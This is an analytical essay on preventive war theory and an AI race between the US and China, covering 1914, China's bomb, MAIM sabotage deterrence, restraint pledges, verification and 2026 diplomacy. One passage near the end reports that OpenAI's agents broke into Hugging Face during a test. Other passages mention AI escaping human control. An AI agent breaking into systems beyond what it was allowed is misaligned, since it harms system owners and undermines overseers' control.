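Historians have debated preventive motives in 1914 more than in any other case. That summer Russia adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had already raised the problem with the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow. According to Jagow's later account, Moltke said that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should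 fight while it could still win.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland draws partly on this case to argue that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power concludes that it is in deep and lasting decline. In his view, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, deliberately sought war in July 1914 because he wanted to fight before Russia became too strong, and he worked to make Russia look responsible.

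Jack Levy, one critic of this interpretation, argues that German leaders would have preferred a local war in which Austria crushed Serbia while Russia stayed out. Part of the dispute is over why Bethmann sent telegrams to Vienna on the night of 29–30 July urging restraint. Copeland thinks he wanted to shift the blame, while the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks he was really trying to pull back. Other historians, including Christopher Clark, object to placing so much responsibility on Berlin.

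Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a general war, but did not cause one by itself. In his account, Russia could not credibly promise to leave Austria's interests in the Balkans alone, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way and Russia would have been tempted to press harder. Such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth offering.

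One objection to the preventive explanation is that Germany passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution. Copeland answers that Germany was still gaining strength then and had reason to wait. The model supports this answer, since a state in the model has no preventive reason to attack while its own chances are improving.

The model fits less well in assuming that a government knows what it would lose in a war. German leaders took a terrible risk to avoid a danger whose size they could only guess. Germany lost about two million soldiers, its monarchy and more than a tenth of its territory. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year its army was supposed to reach full strength, although three years of war contributed heavily to the collapse.

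### The American debate about China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John F. Kennedy. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

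Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would change little. He expected the United States to remain so far ahead that China would not dare to use nuclear weapons unless an attack threatened the survival of its government. He also thought that bombing the known plants would probably delay the program by only a few years, and that there might be others Washington did not know about. On 15 September 1964, the senior advisers of Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. The president accepted their advice, and China tested its bomb a month later.

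The US decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 fits the case in which a state expects its military chances to fall only slightly. Washington expected to keep an enormous lead, while an attack could have started a war in Asia and would only have delayed the Chinese bomb. Kennedy and Robert Johnson seem to have disagreed mainly about how much a Chinese bomb would matter, and the officials who made the decision shared Johnson's view. The case provides little evidence about what they would have done if they had expected China to become able to disarm the United States.

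It also shows how hard it is to judge a secret program from outside. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but the debris from the test contained enriched uranium. The analysts had therefore misjudged what the Chinese plants were producing.

### When the rival's progress is hidden

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war take the shift in power as given. In their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat it as the result of a state's choice to invest in weapons. If its rival could see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state would have no reason to invest. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty in their model. A state may start a secret program hoping to finish it undetected, and its rival may attack on a false suspicion. Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which was meant to stop weapons programs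 that no longer existed.

With the earlier numbers, a declining state would attack even if it thought its rival was probably not close to a breakthrough. Suppose the breakthrough would cut the declining state's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. If it is coming, waiting is worth 1. If it is not, the declining state's chances stay the same and waiting is worth 3.7, assuming that the rival still offers everything this year. Fighting is worth 3, so the declining state attacks if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 26 percent. If it attacked at an estimate of 30 percent and that estimate was correct, seven out of ten such attacks would be mistakes, because no breakthrough was coming and waiting would have been worth more.

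States can only partly observe each other's AI programs, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't detect a breakthrough inside it. The volume by Kreps and colleagues considers whether the greater danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that the two are hard to separate, because a race gives each side more reason to hide its progress and to fear what the other is hiding.

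### Whether either superpower would attack over AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence could also give rivals a reason to attack. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, Chinese or Russian leaders would see an American project as a threat to their states' survival. They might decide that a limited attack on data centers and chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project succeed. It could involve cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

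They do not claim that these assumptions are true, only that anyone who accepts them should expect racing to provoke an attack. They allow three exceptions:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do, which contradicts the case for racing.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
- The rival believes it can win the race, in which case the United States might lose.

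The last exception comes closest to describing 2026, since China is only months behind and can still hope to catch up. But it might lose that hope if the American lead grew rapidly, and the incentive to attack would then return.

Even a government that wanted to attack might have no useful way to do it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, responds to a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point when an attack would become necessary. These objections are a bigger problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument than any doubt about whether a threatened state would want to attack.

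In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine which conditions would create pressure for a preventive attack, and they think one is unlikely. Much depends on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, takes the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who understand how much AI could change may prepare for it better but may also see more reason to attack.

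Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. They see a benefit in this, because leaders who do not believe in a danger will not start a war over it, but such leaders may also underestimate the risk that an AI escapes human control. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI program, and it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research.

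However, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk to keep its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They therefore criticize Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead, which seems to assume that China wouldn't attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first.

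The Cuban missile crisis only partly supports the claim that a state that expects to be dominated might attack first. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he and Khrushchev reached a bargain that both could check. American aircraft photographed the ships carrying the missiles away. A state that has just trained a better model has nothing comparable to remove, so it would find it harder to reassure its rival.

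Most of these writers could accept the same basic logic and still disagree about the risk because their estimates differ. Suppose a government values its present position at 100, life under a dominant rival at 20 and nuclear war at 0. It thinks there is some chance that its rival is about to gain a DSA, and it is considering a limited attack. The attack may fail to stop the rival and may lead to nuclear war. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that the government would accept.

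| Chance that the rival is about to gain a DSA | If the attack has a 10% chance of stopping it | If the attack has a 50% chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 56% |

For example, if the government sees an even chance of a DSA, waiting is worth 60 on average. An attack that had an even chance of stopping the rival would be worth 80 if it stayed limited, so the government would accept up to a 25 percent risk of nuclear war.

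Katzke and Futerman assume the bottom row, where leaders are nearly certain that superintelligence would be decisive. The RAND newsletter's doubts about targets and intelligence point to the column with a 10 percent chance of success. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders today are probably closer to the top row but that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could quickly move them down. None of these writers can say how likely a limited attack would be to turn into nuclear war, and the likelihood might differ between a cyberattack and a missile strike.

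The table overstates the value of attacking because it treats the damage from a successful attack as permanent. Strikes on data centers would probably only delay a program, as American planners expected of strikes on China's nuclear plants. A year's delay would be valuable to a state that was nearly level and could use the time to catch up, but much less valuable to one that was far behind.

An attacker might also target assets outside its rival's homeland, such as Taiwan's chip factories. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A blockade could cut off American companies' chip supply without a strike on American territory. But China claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, so Washington might be unable to tell whether a blockade was meant to take the island or to stop an American lead in AI.

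## What could make a rival's lead tolerable

A leading state that wants to avoid being attacked can make peace more attractive to its rival. If states fight because wealth is divided unequally, the leader should give its rival more of the new wealth. If they fight because they fear losing what they already have, sharing new wealth may achieve little on its own, and the leader has to become unable or unwilling to take the rival's existing holdings.

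### Sharing wealth or sharing strength

In the earlier example of an unequal split, the richer state had 91 units of resources, the poorer one had 11, and the richer one had an even chance of seizing everything. The poorer state would have accepted up to a 50 percent risk of destruction just to end that threat. Suppose the richer state now gives it 20 units' worth of food, medicine and housing, but would stop this aid if they went to war. The poorer state lives better but can still lose everything, so the highest risk it would accept falls only to about 47 percent.

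If the richer state instead hands over 20 units of productive capacity, such as power stations, factories and AI chips, its share of the combined resources falls from 89 percent to 70 percent. When attacking takes three times as many resources as defending, conquest requires a share above 75 percent, so the richer state could no longer win even if neither side had nuclear weapons.

Sharing capacity is riskier for the giver. If attacking takes half the resources that defending does, either state can overthrow the other with just over a third of the combined resources. A gift of 20 units would then leave the poorer state as exposed as before, and a gift of 24 would let it overthrow the richer state. Sharing capacity therefore reassures both sides only when defense has the advantage.

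Sharing technology for civilian use alone is hard. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Confining AI to civilian uses such as medicine and farming would be even harder. The leader might instead keep the AI in its own data centers and let the rival use it remotely, but the leader could then threaten to switch off services the rival had come to depend on.

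Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats could draw attention to benefits that would reach other countries anyway, such as progress against disease. That would raise the value of peace to a rival, but it would not reduce the United States' ability to dominate that rival.

A promise to share military technology later also has to be believable. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defenses with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even sell his country milking machines. An American offer to share advanced AI with China would meet the same objection as long as Washington restricts sales of AI chips to China.

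### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest mainly propose what they call restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it gained AI that made doing so easy, and would try to convince them of this. They argue that the purpose is to spare the United States a preventive war, not to do China a favor. They also point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

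A government can promise restraint even if it intends to break its word, so Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that it could accept to make the promise more convincing.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Possible example | Does it make breaking the promise more expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies could hold it to | Yes |
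| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A permanent budget for that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets some or all back if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes |

Sunk and installment costs reveal little about a government's intentions. A restrained government would pay them to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would have even more to gain, since it could later dominate its rival. Once the aggressive government had a DSA, the money already spent would give it no reason to hold back.

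Tying hands can work, but in Patell and Guest's basic model, a pledge restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. A government that values domination at 50 and expects a penalty of 5 for breaking the pledge will sign it, wait and then break it. A rival could learn something from a refusal to sign only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than have a DSA and leave it unused, perhaps because it feared the rival would eventually catch up.

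The usual penalties for breaking a promise might also disappear just when they were needed. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they benefited from it. Other countries normally punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a DSA might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired for its inventions than rule as a tyrant. But they think this probably wouldn't be enough to make the pledge credible by itself.

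The power shift problem is that the leader's power grows relative to any penalty. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion, about 3 percent of its annual output, with a neutral country and would lose the money if it attacked China. If the American economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, the deposit would equal about a quarter of 1 percent of annual output.

The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because gaining great power changes existing ones. Suppose each new president has only a 10 percent chance of being willing to use a DSA against China, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the next five would be willing is 41 percent. So even if Beijing could verify that the current president was sincere, it would have little assurance about future US intentions.

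Reducible costs come closest to solving the power shift problem, because the leader can choose what to put at risk. Patell and Guest suggest placing many American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would become more valuable as AI did. But the deposit would have to be enormous to matter. A state powerful enough to dominate China might also be able to take its chips back, though it would have to move against the host and China at the same time to prevent the chips from being destroyed.

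Changes inside the American government might help with the type shift problem. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but that wording might not cover a first strike with AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States was about to have them.

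None of these measures would reassure a government that was sure the United States would gain a DSA and wanted to use it. Real governments are less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose again that a rival would fight if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of losing its independence. If it is certain that the United States will gain a DSA, it can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of abuse, but if it sees only a 25 percent chance of a DSA, it can tolerate up to a 40 percent chance of abuse. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would also need U.S. restraint to last only until then. But clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would remove much of this uncertainty, and promises that had been good enough might suddenly stop reassuring the rival.

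### Removing the option to dominate

A rival would not have to trust American intentions if the United States could make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for a decisive strategic advantage, or systems that would refuse to help dominate another country even when their own government told them to.

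A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would be completely reassured, but Patell and Guest see four obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed.
- An AI that never worked on weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them.
- A safe system could help build a successor without the same limits.

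A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. Building in that refusal would be technically very hard, and it might prevent people from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

The guarantee could instead apply to weapons. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defense. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack. Its owner would want to be able to trigger it with a fake attack, and its enemy would want to keep it from detecting a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to determine its own location. Even so, active shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because the owner could otherwise attack with the rest.

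Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying some of the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The procedure began only when a government complained, whereas a system triggered by sensor data might cripple an innocent country after a false alarm. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like automatic degradation today, and they are not sure that it should.

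### Protection under the rival's own control

A slower-growing state could invest in forces that would survive an attack. The value of these forces does not depend on who is president of the United States, so they avoid the type shift problem. They would also protect the state's holdings without requiring the leading state to share anything or slow down.

An American plan from 1979 shows how such forces might work. President Jimmy Carter approved moving 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. The designers planned removable covers so that Soviet satellites could check for extra missiles. Reagan canceled the plan in 1981.

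Suppose a state hides 100 launchers among 2,000 shelters. An attacker with 1,000 warheads can strike only half the shelters. Even if 95 percent of those strikes succeed, about 52 launchers survive on average. Without the empty shelters, the attacker could aim several warheads at each launcher, and very few would survive. But this protection disappears if AI helps the attacker work out which shelters are occupied.

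None of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt confident predicting how AI would change security. Relying on one kind of hiding place is therefore dangerous. A government would do better to use several kinds, and to keep developing its own AI so that it could notice when a hiding place stopped working.

Nuclear forces also do little against smaller threats, such as cyberattacks on the power grid or pressure over a disputed island. A state would need protected computer networks, air defenses and stocks of essential goods to withstand these. Many such defenses are useless for conquest, so the leading state could let its rival have them, or even sell them to it, at little risk. Missile defense is an exception, since it can make a first strike more attractive.

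The leader can make its rival's forces safer by not developing the means to find them. That would reduce the rival's incentive to attack first, but American supporters of damage limitation would object to giving up a way to reduce losses in a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping a lead from becoming decisive through the threat of sabotage, which requires neither trust nor the leader's consent. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

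The rivals would have two reasons to act. The leading state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use it to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that MAIM therefore already describes the relationship between AI-enabled superpowers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centers.

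The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because under MAIM a state threatens to strike first at a project that has not yet harmed it, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The proposal is therefore meant to make the preventive attacks described earlier so predictable that nobody has to carry one out.

Critics of the proposal include Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND, Wildeford and Delaney at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Oscar Delaney later reviewed the debate, including a reply to the critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, in the IAPS article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He takes the case of an American lead and breaks the argument into three claims:

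- China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it (70 percent likely in his estimate).
- If so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).
- The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole sequence happens. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step in the argument seems likely.

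One difficulty is that China might miss the moment to act, either because a sudden improvement in algorithms needed no new buildings or because its experts doubted for too long that current methods could lead to superintelligence. Delaney notes, however, that an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years and that American companies are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. Even so, it is easier to know what a laboratory has built than to predict what that will lead to.

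The lack of a clear threshold is another problem. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious reason to act. One answer is that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably take more risks if it knew NATO would never do so. China could also begin with minor sabotage to show what it would not tolerate.

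Minor sabotage could still escalate. AI data centers serve the ordinary economy and perhaps the armed forces, so a strike meant to delay one project might look like the start of a wider war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the danger would grow if developers learned to protect their projects against covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile attack would then remain. Each side might therefore have to leave its AI projects partly unprotected to keep MAIM stable. Delaney lists several policies that would follow, including stopping short of the strictest cybersecurity. Weaker security conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, stopping terrorists from stealing the most capable models.

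Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that softer measures could replace deterrence. Patell and Guest quote them as writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and object that this ignores the possibility of building such trust deliberately. The type shift problem gives Hendrycks and Khoja a good reason for their doubts, but MAIM has its own problem with threatened holdings, because it protects the follower by making the leader expect attacks on its own territory.

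MAIM looks more promising as a way to start negotiations than as a permanent arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow AI development but not stop it for good. Delaney adds that a government afraid enough of superintelligence to sabotage a rival's project would probably accept limits on its own project. The two sides could then slow down together, if each could check that the other had.

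### Agreed limits and verification

Under restraint, a state could have a DSA but would promise not to use it, whereas a limit on AI development is meant to prevent a DSA from arising. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the nuclear powers used agreements to remove weapons that made both sides less safe, and explains why AI would be harder to limit.

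Their best example is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are studying models' internal structure to work out what they can do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

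Fujimoto and Benz list other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. Nuclear weapons need large, distinctive facilities, whereas software is easy to copy. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty might be out of date before it was negotiated. Existing arms control agreements are also in trouble. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

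Inspectors also have to detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret AI project. If the project needs a year to produce that lead, they have a 93 percent chance of finding it in time. If an intelligence explosion shortens the year to two months, their chance falls to 36 percent. An agreement could give inspectors more time by limiting how much computing power any country could bring together, since large data centers are easier to find than software. Patell and Guest expect that ruling out secret data centers might require invasive tracking of chips, and inspectors might also learn how to build better AI.

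Special hardware could enforce limits on what chips compute without revealing everything they do. In 2025, researchers developing the idea thought it might need several more years of work. The leader would have to accept limits before its lead became decisive, so the hardware might arrive too late.

Governments could limit the equipment needed for a disarming strike rather than AI itself. Thousands of orbiting interceptors would be much easier to count than improvements to a model. Such a limit would leave the United States and China free to use AI for medicine and industry, and China could tolerate an American lead more easily if the United States lacked the equipment to carry out such a strike. But the limit could not prevent a breakthrough in analyzing existing sensor data, and robotic factories might produce the forbidden equipment soon after a country left the agreement.

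Even a perfectly verified limit would not settle who should be ahead. A freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. A frightened rival might accept that if the advantage was too small to be dangerous, but a rival that cared mainly about its share would demand time to catch up first.

If governments are not ready for limits, Fujimoto and Benz favor confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities easier to understand without restricting them. The United States and China agreed on modest measures of this kind in 2026.

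### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

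In September the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither government said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

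The usefulness of the planned US-China AI incident channel will depend on which incidents get reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. If something similar happened to a Chinese bank, a prompt explanation could keep Beijing from treating it as an American attack.

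On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests would help each side understand its own systems, but they would not show Beijing what the most capable American models could do unless Washington disclosed the results.

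At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Public reports do not make clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place or whether the incident channel is working.

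Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Those talks could eventually deal with the safety of each side's retaliatory forces, which matters more to a state that fears domination than any exchange about AI incidents. The declaration adds little, because the three countries, along with Britain and France, said the same in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

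These steps address misunderstandings that could start a war in a crisis. They don't change how much stronger one country may become, so a state would still have reason to fear a DSA. A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions and the changed politics in Washington after the midterm elections to test the improved relations. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said the September summit's limited results might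 already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. It also means Beijing does not yet have to decide whether it could tolerate a decisive American lead.
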